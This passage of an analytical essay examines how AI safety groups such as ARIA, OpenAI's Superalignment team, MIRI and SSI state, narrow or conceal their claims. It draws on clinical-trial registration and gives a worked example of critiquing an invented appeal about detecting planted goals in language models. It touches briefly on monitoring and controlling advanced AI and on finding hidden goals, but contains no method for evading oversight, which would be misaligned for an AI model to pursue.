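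ARIA has therefore kept a version of its first aim and largely set aside the second. Existing cyber-physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing, and Ammann hopes to move into areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve.

ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. A sceptic might still point out that the programme has moved towards uses of formal verification that critics had already accepted. Dickson agreed that it works for checking software and mainly doubted its use in the physical world. ARIA says robust tools are most urgently needed in cybersecurity, where results also come sooner. ARIA's stated reasons and the critics' objections could both explain the changes.

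ARIA says that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". This is plausible for the toolkit, but harder to reconcile with the loss of the gatekeeper consensus. But ARIA named the aim it was setting aside, gave its reasons and kept the original plan available. This was an announced change, like Anthropic's version 3.0, rather than a retreat to the motte.

### Whether the narrowing has produced anything new

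By Lakatos's test, a narrower claim should predict or enable something new, and one of the agenda's early predictions has done well. Tegmark and Omohundro admitted in 2023 that AI could not yet verify code as automatically as they needed, but they expected that it soon would. In September 2025, Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use.

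These results are encouraging about the verifier, but they are much weaker evidence about the other two components, because the researchers supplied the specifications and the programs didn't have to control anything physical. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification.

ARIA's narrower programme has more definite targets than before. Late in 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to carry out adversarial evaluation. If an attacker gets through a verified component, ARIA will have to find out whether the proof, the specification or the model of the attacker was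 wrong.

Success would have a partial precedent. About a decade ago, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that verified components could withstand sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That work took a lot of human labour. Ammann expects AI to reduce the labour enough for engineers to verify much larger systems, but her May 2026 plan presents this as a goal to demonstrate before the current programme ends in late 2027, not as a result.

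So far, the narrowing has made the agenda easier to test but has produced few results. It has also shielded the agenda from some criticism, since a misleading chatbot no longer counts against the version Ammann describes. If verified components survive attack and AI makes them much cheaper to build, the bounded claim will deserve support on its own merits. A verified firewall would still be very weak evidence that proofs can control AGI, and proponents who cited it to argue for the "only path" would be using support for the modest claim (the motte) to defend the strong one (the bailey).

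## Whether dated, registered or undisclosed claims change behaviour

ARIA expects to demonstrate its verified components by late 2027, which should make that goal harder to drop quietly than a promise to make AI controllable one day. Requiring researchers to say in advance what they will show, and by when, might stop them from later pretending to have claimed something else. Researchers in medicine and psychology have tried this and measured some of the effects.

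### Heart trials before and after registration

A clinical trial normally has a primary outcome, the result it is mainly meant to test, and several secondary ones. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten independent outcomes. At the usual statistical threshold, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of seeming to show a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Researchers who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success in more than a fifth of such trials.

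In outcome switching, researchers replace a claim that failed with one that their data support, which resembles a retreat to the motte. For example, if a drug was meant to prevent heart attacks and doesn't, they might report that it lowered blood pressure and write as if that had been their question all along. The resemblance is incomplete, because the new outcome may be no more modest than the old one, and the researchers may never go back to the claim about heart attacks.

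Registration is supposed to prevent this. Before a trial starts, researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure in a dated public register. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

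All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered in advance. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those researchers had been free to call that measure their primary outcome, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

The perfect split between the two periods is also the study's main weakness, because anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some alternatives. For example, 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later drugs did not face a harder test in that respect. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become much more involved in running its trials. They say they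 can't show that registration caused the change.

Fertility trials also suggest that null results can become more common for reasons other than registration, though the evidence is weak. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 trials from four leading medical journals. The share with no significant primary result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after major journals had begun to require registration. The first period contains only five trials. Trials in the field also became much larger over the same years.

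### When nobody checks the register

Registration did not stop outcome switching. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's protocol or register entry. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. On average, a paper included more than five new outcomes that it did not label as new.

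The figure of 58 overstates the problem for the main results because it also counts undeclared changes to secondary outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes. The team did not try to judge motives. An earlier review it cites found that outcome switching favoured significant results in only about half the trials where researchers had checked.

The project's team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change outcomes. The team added two outcomes to its own study after it had begun, and disclosed this. The same distinction separates Anthropic's announced change to its scaling policy from a motte-and-bailey retreat.

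Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare changes to outcomes. But the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

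In the earlier model of a grant applicant, critics made little difference when a challenge did the applicant little harm. COMPare found something similar. Using the register, a team could establish in one to seven hours per trial what the researchers had originally said they would measure, but the researchers lost little when the journal declined to print the correction.

### Accepting a paper before the results

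Some psychology journals publish Registered Reports. Before anyone knows a study's result, reviewers assess its question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish it. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

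Nobody assigned papers to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis, perhaps because they are replicating a finding they suspect won't hold up. That choice probably explains some of the gap. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe in a field where people test ideas they are unsure of, so reviewing studies before the results are known probably explains some of it too.

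Registered Reports also greatly reduce what a researcher gains by finding a more flattering outcome, because the paper has already been accepted. Registration alone leaves that reward in place. A funder could copy this by telling the group with the lie-detecting monitor that its renewal depends on running the promised test on a larger model, whether or not the monitor passes. This would work for a test that takes a year, but it is much less useful for a claim that a method will control superintelligence, because neither the funder nor the group can yet write down the test.

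### OpenAI's four years and 20%

OpenAI came closer than most to registering such a claim. *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, announced a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said in the opening that it was starting the team to solve "this problem within four years". Further down, it gave a somewhat narrower goal, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It added in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved.

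This gives critics a deadline of July 2027 and a rough test. OpenAI also called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, so failure would not show that it had misled anyone.

OpenAI's promise of computing power was unclear. In one place it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort", and in another that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute. Others soon repeated the promise more loosely. SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, wrote of 20% of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to acquire. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike saying "20% of compute is not a small amount".

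To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing a year. The first three readings below come from a source who spoke to *Fortune*. The last is the looser reading and assumes that OpenAI's supply doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Units due in the first year | Units due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
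| 5% every year | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 | 20 |
| 20% of all the computing OpenAI would have | 20 | 300 |

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever left, Leike resigned a few days later, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, and one said the company had never told the team how to calculate the share.

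These sources were anonymous, partly because former employees could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. Readers couldn't check the story in full, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. When Leike left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described an approach that Kahn summarised as relying more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

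On the third reading in the table, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute by May 2024 without breaking its promise. After it disbanded the team, it could keep the promise only by counting other teams' work, which the wording arguably allows. A recruit in 2023 could have cleared up most of this ambiguity by asking how many chips the team would get in its first quarter and who could refuse a request for more.

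The number still helped outsiders find the shortfall within eleven months, much as definite claims have done in medicine. If OpenAI had said only that it took superintelligence seriously, Kahn would have had no promise to compare with the team's budget. By these accounts, though, the promise did not get the researchers their chips.

OpenAI's more recent statements treat the problem as unsolved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed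 that developers hold to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". How much this would bind developers depends on who picks the milestone.

This position is far from the goal of solving the core challenges by July 2027. But OpenAI has not claimed that this is what it meant in 2023, so the change isn't a retreat to the motte. Anyone who joined in 2023 because of the four-year goal could reasonably ask OpenAI whether the goal still holds, and the deadline gives them a good reason to ask before it passes.

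### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI went from publishing forecasts to publishing very little within a year. In March, MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) forecast how much progress it would make that year in each of five research areas. In November, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI specifically decided to release them. He described new research that combined MIRI's theoretical interests with writing software, but wouldn't give the technical details.

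Soares's most serious reason was that the research might help people build dangerous AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic lets computers calculate with upper and lower limits, so that users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and an alignment result like that would be worth sharing widely. Probability theory doesn't by itself allow a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to developing the machine learning that does. Soares thought a good theory of how to aim powerful AI might be like probability theory, and that nobody could tell in advance.

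Publication can't be undone, so if this worry is right, a donor who insists on seeing the results could make everyone less safe. Soares conceded that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence them, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

Soares's other reasons were about speed. Researchers had been holding back from ideas until they had considered whether the ideas might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and he thought it did the outsiders little good. These are sensible reasons to write fewer papers, but Soares acknowledged that one drawback of the policy was that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the research was worth supporting.

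MIRI's *November 2018 newsletter* (2018) opened a fundraiser four days after his announcement. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. Nobody can tell how much more the same fundraiser would have raised under the old policy, if any. Some donors may have trusted MIRI because of its earlier work, whatever they thought of the review Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016.

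Donors could still check MIRI's hiring against its stated goal. MIRI had aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018–2019 and reported two hires so far during the fundraiser. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), published the following May, reported three and said that six to eight by the end of the year was now most likely. The same review called 2018 "a great year" and said that research had "continued apace", which outsiders could not check.

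In December 2020, MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares had written two years earlier that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon, but he gave no date for "soon", so a critic can't say whether he was wrong.

MIRI deserves credit for this announcement. Because its research was secret, it could have kept saying that the work was going well, or quietly turned to something else, and donors would have had no published results to contradict it. But the donors of 2018 had to wait two years for the announcement, and because the details remained private, other researchers couldn't learn much from the failure.

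### Safe Superintelligence

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to its website, as quoted in Fortune (2025), SSI had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

SSI raised billions of dollars while making little more than that public. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that it raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia invested another $5 billion, bringing the reported total to $8 billion, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at $7 billion. The deal also gave SSI about ten times as much computing power, according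 to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

The Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) noted in August that SSI had published no research in two years. For a long time, its website had little besides a short mission statement and job advertisements. Sutskever had said more in interviews, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research after five years of progress mainly from scale, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. Those remarks explain why SSI might want a new method, but they don't describe the method or how it would be safe. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* adds that SSI has not disclosed how its system is designed, how it is being trained, or when it will be ready.

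Nvidia's investment in SSI may well be a sign of progress, as Xataka says, because large investors can ask to see unpublished work. But an investor mainly needs to believe that the company will become more valuable, and Nvidia also makes the chips that SSI will use. Neither is a reason to think that SSI's safety work is ahead of its capabilities.

SSI's claim that safety is ahead of capabilities would be hard to refute even if it published all its code, because it has not said how it compares the two. In 2018, MIRI kept its results private but said roughly what they were for and admitted how little evidence it could offer. An SSI investor could have asked for a rule, such as a safety test that each model must pass before SSI trains a larger one, and checked before each funding round that SSI had followed it. If any investor did, the public hasn't seen the rule.

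The promise of a single product is more definite, because everyone would notice if SSI sold an ordinary model first. Sutskever prepared people for that change in the November interview, when he said that SSI might give up going straight to superintelligence, partly because he saw value in the world seeing powerful AI. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on another podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Anyone could check that date, but it came from Baker, so SSI could miss it without contradicting its own public statements.

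### Dating a claim that has to stay secret

The danger that worried Soares is a reason to hide a method, and sometimes a result, but seldom a reason to leave supporters without any record of what a group expected. A secretive group can write down a prediction and publish a *cryptographic hash* of the document, a short string of characters computed from its text. The string reveals practically nothing about the contents, provided the document includes some random characters to prevent guessing. When the group later releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text is unchanged.

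For example, in November 2018 MIRI could have written down which problem its new software should solve by the end of 2019 and what would persuade its leaders to stop, then sealed the page. If even the outcome was too dangerous to publish, a reviewer trusted by both MIRI and its donors could have read the page and reported only whether the prediction came true. The reviewer would need a lot of time, as Open Philanthropy's staff did in 2016, and would be one more person who might leak the contents.

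A group could cheat by sealing twenty predictions and revealing only the three that came true, much as researchers once chose which of ten outcomes to report. To prevent this, the group would have to say at the start how many predictions it had sealed and when it would open them, and its donors would have to remember to ask for all of them.

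## How a critic can establish which claim is being defended

Few groups register or seal their predictions, so a critic usually has to work out what a proponent is claiming from papers, posts and funding appeals. Seven steps make this easier, and none of them requires guessing at anyone's motives:

1. Find the dated text that asked for support.
2. Split it into separate claims and rank them by strength.
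3. Put the modest definition in place of the disputed term, and see whether the conclusion and the request still follow.
4. Ask what the promised result would be sufficient for, what would count against it, and by when.
5. Criticise the strong and modest readings separately, before the proponent chooses one.
6. If the proponent doesn't hold the strong claim, ask them to reject it in public.
7. Read what they publish afterwards.

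### Starting from the request for support

Suppose that an invented research group posts this appeal on 2 March:

> Our method lets developers understand what a language model wants. Once developers understand what a model wants, they can release it safely. We are seeking £2 million to bring this understanding to frontier models within three years.

The critic should start with the group's funding appeal, because that is what a funder will act on. The group's technical paper is more carefully worded, so a critic who starts there may find nothing wrong. Starting with a podcast remark may lead the critic to attack a claim that nobody paid for. The critic should also note the appeal's date, which shows what the group said before anyone objected, and save a copy, because web pages change.

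The three sentences contain at least four claims, from weakest to strongest:

- The method can identify a goal that researchers have trained into a small model.
- Within three years, it will do the same for frontier models.
- It will also find goals that nobody planted.
- Knowing a model's goals is enough to release it safely.

Only the first claim has any evidence behind it. According to the paper, the researchers trained each of their small models to pursue one of eight goals, and the method identified the right goal 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The fourth claim differs in kind from the others, because a model with harmless goals could still make a disastrous mistake. If the critic doesn't separate the claims, the group can answer an objection to the fourth with its evidence for the first.

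### The substitution test

A critic can test a word that may have two meanings by substituting the author's own definition in each place the word appears, as Shackel did with Foucault's use of "truth". Foucault wrote that truth is centred on scientific discourse and the institutions that produce it, and that the real political question is truth itself. In the same essay, he said that "truth" should be understood as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. With that definition substituted, Foucault's first claim becomes that a system for producing statements is centred on scientific institutions, which is hard to dispute but not very exciting.

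The invented paper says that a developer "understands what a model wants" when the method picks the model's planted goal from the list of eight. With that definition, the appeal becomes:

> Our method lets developers pick out which of eight planted goals a small model has, 70% of the time. Once developers can do this, they can release the model safely. We are seeking £2 million to bring this ability to frontier models within three years.

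The first sentence is still true, but the second no longer makes sense, because a developer who planted the goal already knows what it is. The third describes a possible research project, but a funder would probably ask why it was worth £2 million. The request therefore depended, at least partly, on a stronger meaning of "understand" than the paper supports.

The definition has to come from the proponent, because a critic who invents a weak one can make any sentence look silly. The test works only on words that change meaning. If the proponent instead switches between two separate claims, the critic can delete the strong sentence and see whether the rest would justify the request.

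### Questions for the proponent

The critic can now send the group three questions:

- If the method works as you hope, what could a developer safely do that it can't do now?
- What result would persuade you that the method won't work on frontier models?
- When do you expect to have that result?

The first question covers what the method would achieve, and the second checks that the claim could fail. Without the third, the group could answer every failure by saying that the method isn't ready yet.

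Asking these questions is better than accusing the group of a motte-and-bailey. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admitted to accidentally switching between two ideas uncomfortably often, with only a faint feeling that anything had changed. The commenter thought that shouting the term at someone who had done this would make them defensive and less likely to check whether they had. The questions also encourage people to follow Scott Alexander's advice, quoted in the post, to stop using the disputed word and talk about the thing itself.

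### Criticising both readings

The critic can publish objections without waiting for a reply if they cover both readings. Shackel did this with Foucault. A defender might say that Foucault wasn't redefining the word "truth" but proposing a theory, on which a belief is true if society manufactures it in a certain way. Shackel replied that any theory of truth must imply that "the sun revolves around the earth" is true only if the sun revolves around the earth. Society manufactured that belief two thousand years ago, so Foucault's theory implies that the sun went round the earth at the time, which is absurd. Foucault's claims are therefore mundane if he was redefining the word, and his theory is false if he was offering one.

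Shackel made a similar argument about the sociologist David Bloor, who defined knowledge as beliefs that people hold confidently, live by and collectively endorse. Shackel said that under this definition, a sociologist of knowledge can only ask whether collectively endorsed beliefs are collectively endorsed. Asking the interesting question, whether institutions produce beliefs reliably, requires the ordinary meaning of "knowledge".

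The critic of the invented appeal could write:

- *If "understand" means picking out planted goals*, the results support the claim but give no reason to think that a model is safe to release.
- *If it means discovering whatever goals a frontier model has*, the claim could matter a great deal, but the group hasn't tested its method on a frontier model or on a goal that nobody planted.

If a critic attacked only the second reading, the group would probably reply that it never meant that, and the funder would learn very little. But objecting to both readings is enough only if there are no others. The group might mean that the method will catch some dangerous goals in frontier models, as one check among several. Neither objection quite answers that claim, so the critic should ask whether the group means something else.

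### Two possible answers

The group might reply in either of these ways:

| Question | An ambitious answer | A modest answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you mean by "understand"? | Finding the goals of frontier models, including goals nobody planted | Picking out planted goals in small models, as in our paper |
| What would success be enough for? | One of several checks before release; we will correct the second sentence | More research |
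| What would count against it? | Missing most of the goals that an outside team hides in a frontier model | Another laboratory failing to repeat our result |
| By when? | The end of the second year | Within six months |
| Verdict | The group defends most of the strong claim, without evidence so far | The group defends a claim that doesn't support its appeal |

In the ambitious answer, the group openly gives up the claim that its method is enough for safe release and keeps the claim about frontier models, so the funder at least knows what the £2 million would buy. The critic's second objection still stands. The proposed test is useful, but the outside team would also be planting the goals, and a method could find all of those and miss one that arose by accident.

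The modest answer doesn't address the first objection, because the group promised something else in its appeal. This isn't yet a motte-and-bailey. The critic should ask the group to state, on the page where it posted the appeal, that its method won't by itself make a model safe to release. If the group agrees, the critic has no further complaint about that claim. A refusal would suggest a motte-and-bailey but wouldn't prove one.

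The last step can take months. If a new appeal in September repeats the claim about safe release without a better argument, the critic can present the first appeal, the modest reply and the second appeal in order. Without such a repeat, the critic has shown only that the group wrote a careless appeal.

### The natural abstractions hypothesis

Three researchers did something close to this with a real agenda in March 2023. John Wentworth had spent several years on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. In his original version, quoted on the forum reference page *Natural Abstraction*, Wentworth hypothesized that the information about a system that matters far away is much "lower-dimensional" than the system itself, meaning that it takes far fewer numbers to write down. He also hypothesized that these summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that a wide variety of minds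 will learn roughly the same ones.

For example, a mouse running away from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise soon drowns out such small effects. Other animals, people and perhaps AI systems would ignore the hairs for the same reason.

If the hypothesis is right, an AI might have concepts that people could recognise and find inside it. In an especially lucky case, human values might be among those concepts, and even crude alignment methods might work. This very strong claim about what the research could achieve goes far beyond the mathematics Wentworth was doing.

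Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) checked their understanding of Wentworth's agenda with him in person and showed him a draft of their review, *Natural Abstractions*. This reduced the risk of criticizing claims he didn't hold. The review separates two claims that people tended to treat as one. The first is that many minds learn similar concepts. The second is that a particular kind of mathematics describes those concepts, using information that you could recover from many different parts of a system. For example, you can work out the speed of a rotating gear from any small patch of it, whereas the motion of a single atom gives you little information about anything else.

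They split these further, into nine claims in all, and asked which of them the theorems supported. Their judgements on four of the nine, and on one claim about the agenda's usefulness, were roughly as follows:

| Claim | Judgement in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The world allows small, useful summaries | Some version is uncontroversial |
| Most minds learn similar concepts | No theorem implies it, and experiments on neural networks give mixed evidence |
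| These concepts form a roughly discrete set | No theorem shows it |
| Most information can't be recovered from many parts of a system | The theorems don't show it |
| A theory of abstractions would speed up alignment research in general | Valuable if true, but unlikely |

### What the Telephone theorem proved

The main dispute was about Wentworth's Telephone theorem, named after the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Each whisper can carry no more information about the original message than the one before it. Roughly, the theorem is that the amount of information eventually levels off along the line.

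Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. He wrote that this claim was "now basically proven", although he noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the summaries' "dimension". Jenner and colleagues replied that the dimension was the whole claim. They agreed that the world contains such summaries and objected only to the idea that anyone had proved it.

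Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, explains how readers could miss the gap. Wentworth wrote the summary as *f*ₙ, which looks as if it could stand for something short. The reviewers replaced the symbol with its definition, the full probability distribution of the original message given the *n*th whisper. Nothing in that definition makes the summary small. If everyone repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds and the "summary" contains the entire message. This is in effect Shackel's substitution test, and the claim that the summary is small fails it.

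The appendix also includes a case in which an author dropped his own qualification. Wentworth's original post had a whole section explaining that the constraints in the theorem might never hold exactly. In a later project update, he summarised the theorem without saying so and described the quantities as "exactly equal". A critic who had read only one of these texts would have thought either that he was careful or that he was claiming too much, depending on which one it was.

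Jenner and colleagues found other gaps in the theory, including that its theorems measured how much information two minds share but ignored how each mind stores it. A well-encrypted number contains the same information as the original, but nobody without the key can use it. So two minds could share information in this sense without either having concepts the other would recognise.

The definitions also depended on how the researcher divided a system into parts. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, you can infer something about one's position from the other's, so the system contains repeated information. That repeated information can vanish if you describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them.

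The reviewers could make another criticism only because Wentworth had published his expectations. He regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical and had developed the theory to test it. The reviewers noted that in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but that by March 2023 he had published no major ones. He had reported two unpublished attempts. One, on a simple simulated world called the Game of Life, basically didn't work, and the other, on an image-generating network, worked quite well.

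The reviewers suggested a test using a standard set of handwritten digits. A researcher would compute the smallest summary of an image that accounts for the connections between its pixels. If the summary recorded roughly the digit and the handwriting style, that would support the theory. They admitted that a failure would be hard to interpret, because the summary might contain sensible information in a form that nobody could read.

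### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth accepted much of the criticism. He said he had been overexcited when he called the claim basically proven, and had made it too strong. He had relied on intuitions from physics that, in hindsight, were arguably not true in general. He also agreed that the theory needed to cover how minds store concepts and what happens at finite distances, and said he had been working on both.

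He disagreed about how to divide a system into parts. He thought the world itself strongly favours some divisions over others, because physical influences are local. A variable that mixed five distant patches of space would mean little to a creature whose senses don't mix them. One reviewer was tentatively unconvinced, because physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass.

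Wentworth and the reviewer also disagreed about precision. Wentworth thought that researchers should formalise an idea only once they have found the right way to do it, and that academic incentives push people to make their work defensible at the expense of finding the truth. He had written his proof sketches at the level of detail he expected to survive. The reviewer partly sympathised but hadn't realised from the posts that Wentworth saw his results that way, because most of his writing suggested that much of the theoretical work was done. Wentworth then conceded that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his, since the finite case had proved harder than he expected.

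Wentworth admitted that he had made the strong claim, so this wasn't a retreat to the motte. His explanation of the proof sketches would have been more useful in the original posts, but he gave it in answer to a question about his methods, not to excuse the false claim.

In a later retrospective on the review, one of the reviewers stood by the criticisms but regretted not making clear enough how much the two sides differed in optimism. They hadn't seemed to disagree very much in the comments, yet this reviewer still thought Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own view. A critic who goes through a text claim by claim can easily leave such a difference unclear, because the author may concede or defend each sentence reasonably well while newcomers still come away too optimistic.

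### What later work settled

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more limited result. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can observe, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or *latent*. The theorem says when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that in principle someone who knew his could work out hers. Her latent must meet two conditions:

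- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two separate regions. You can estimate the temperature from either region, and once you know it, knowing the state of one region barely helps you predict the state of the other.

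The conditions are sufficient because Bob's latent also has to explain everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's latent, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. The conditions are also necessary because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent. His latent is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine it.

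The theorem deals with some of the 2023 criticisms. It allows for approximation, and one example has numbers. Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. She starts out thinking every possible bias is equally likely. The second batch leaves her with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would be uncertain about that result by at most about 0.12 bits. The dependence on how people divide up the world is now explicit, because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on *X*₁ and *X*₂. The question also became more exact. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's, and by September they were asking when one agent's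 latents would be a function of the other's.

The larger hypothesis remains unproved. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist, and that explaining why different minds converge on the same concepts "wasn't the main focus". They give intuitive reasons to expect convergence and say there is ample evidence for it in practice, citing 2024 research on neural networks. They don't discuss the studies that led the 2023 reviewers to call the evidence mixed, including one in which networks with the same design learned different representations from the same data. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the translation would be to compute, so the objection about scrambled numbers still applies.

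Wentworth and Lorell made a related conjecture about two definitions of a natural latent. Under the strict definition, either observation almost determines the latent, while the looser one allows some uncertainty to remain. For example, a looser latent might be the temperature, if you could learn nearly as much about it from a foggy mirror or goose pimples alone as from both, without learning exactly what it is. They conjectured that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the strict kind. In August 2025, after spending most of four months on the problem, they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and said they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

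The proof relied on an earlier result of theirs that turned out to be false. Lorell (2025) reported in October that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found the error about six weeks after publication. Lorell also offered a replacement for that result, using a different measure of approximation. The August announcement now opens with a notice that says one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it, and links to a new proof from August 2026.

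### Where the procedure can go wrong

A dated text usually has an author the critic can question, which helps the critic avoid charging one person with another's claim. The 2023 reviewers quoted Wentworth's own sentences and didn't hold him responsible for what enthusiastic newcomers believed. A company announcement is harder, because outsiders may not know who wrote the disputed sentence, and a researcher whose name is on the announcement may have objected to that sentence. The critic should then put the questions to the company and avoid drawing conclusions about the researcher, who can still reject the claim in public.

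A critic can mistake an honest update for a retreat. To guard against this, the critic can check whether the proponent admits the change, as Wentworth did in his reply and as he and Lorell did in the notice on their failed proof. Their conjecture again had a claimed proof in August 2026, but it rested on a new argument, so this was not a return to the bailey. The procedure helps much less with people who quietly stop making a claim or who sincerely misremember what they wrote, since a saved copy can correct the mistake but can't show that it was sincere.

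Criticism can punish the clearest authors. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that a critic has to refute every version of a vague claim, whereas a single counterexample can refute a precise one. Gillen and Harwood could find the error in 2025 because Wentworth and Lorell had stated exactly what they thought they had proved. If Wentworth and Lorell had written only that natural latents seem to behave well in practice, nobody could have shown they were wrong, and the field would have learned less.

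Criticising both the strong and the modest reading helps to reduce the advantage of being vague, because a vague author then faces two unanswered objections instead of none. The critic should also report a refusal to answer as a finding, and credit authors who make their errors easy to find. Readers may still think worse of a group whose proof failed than of one that never replied.

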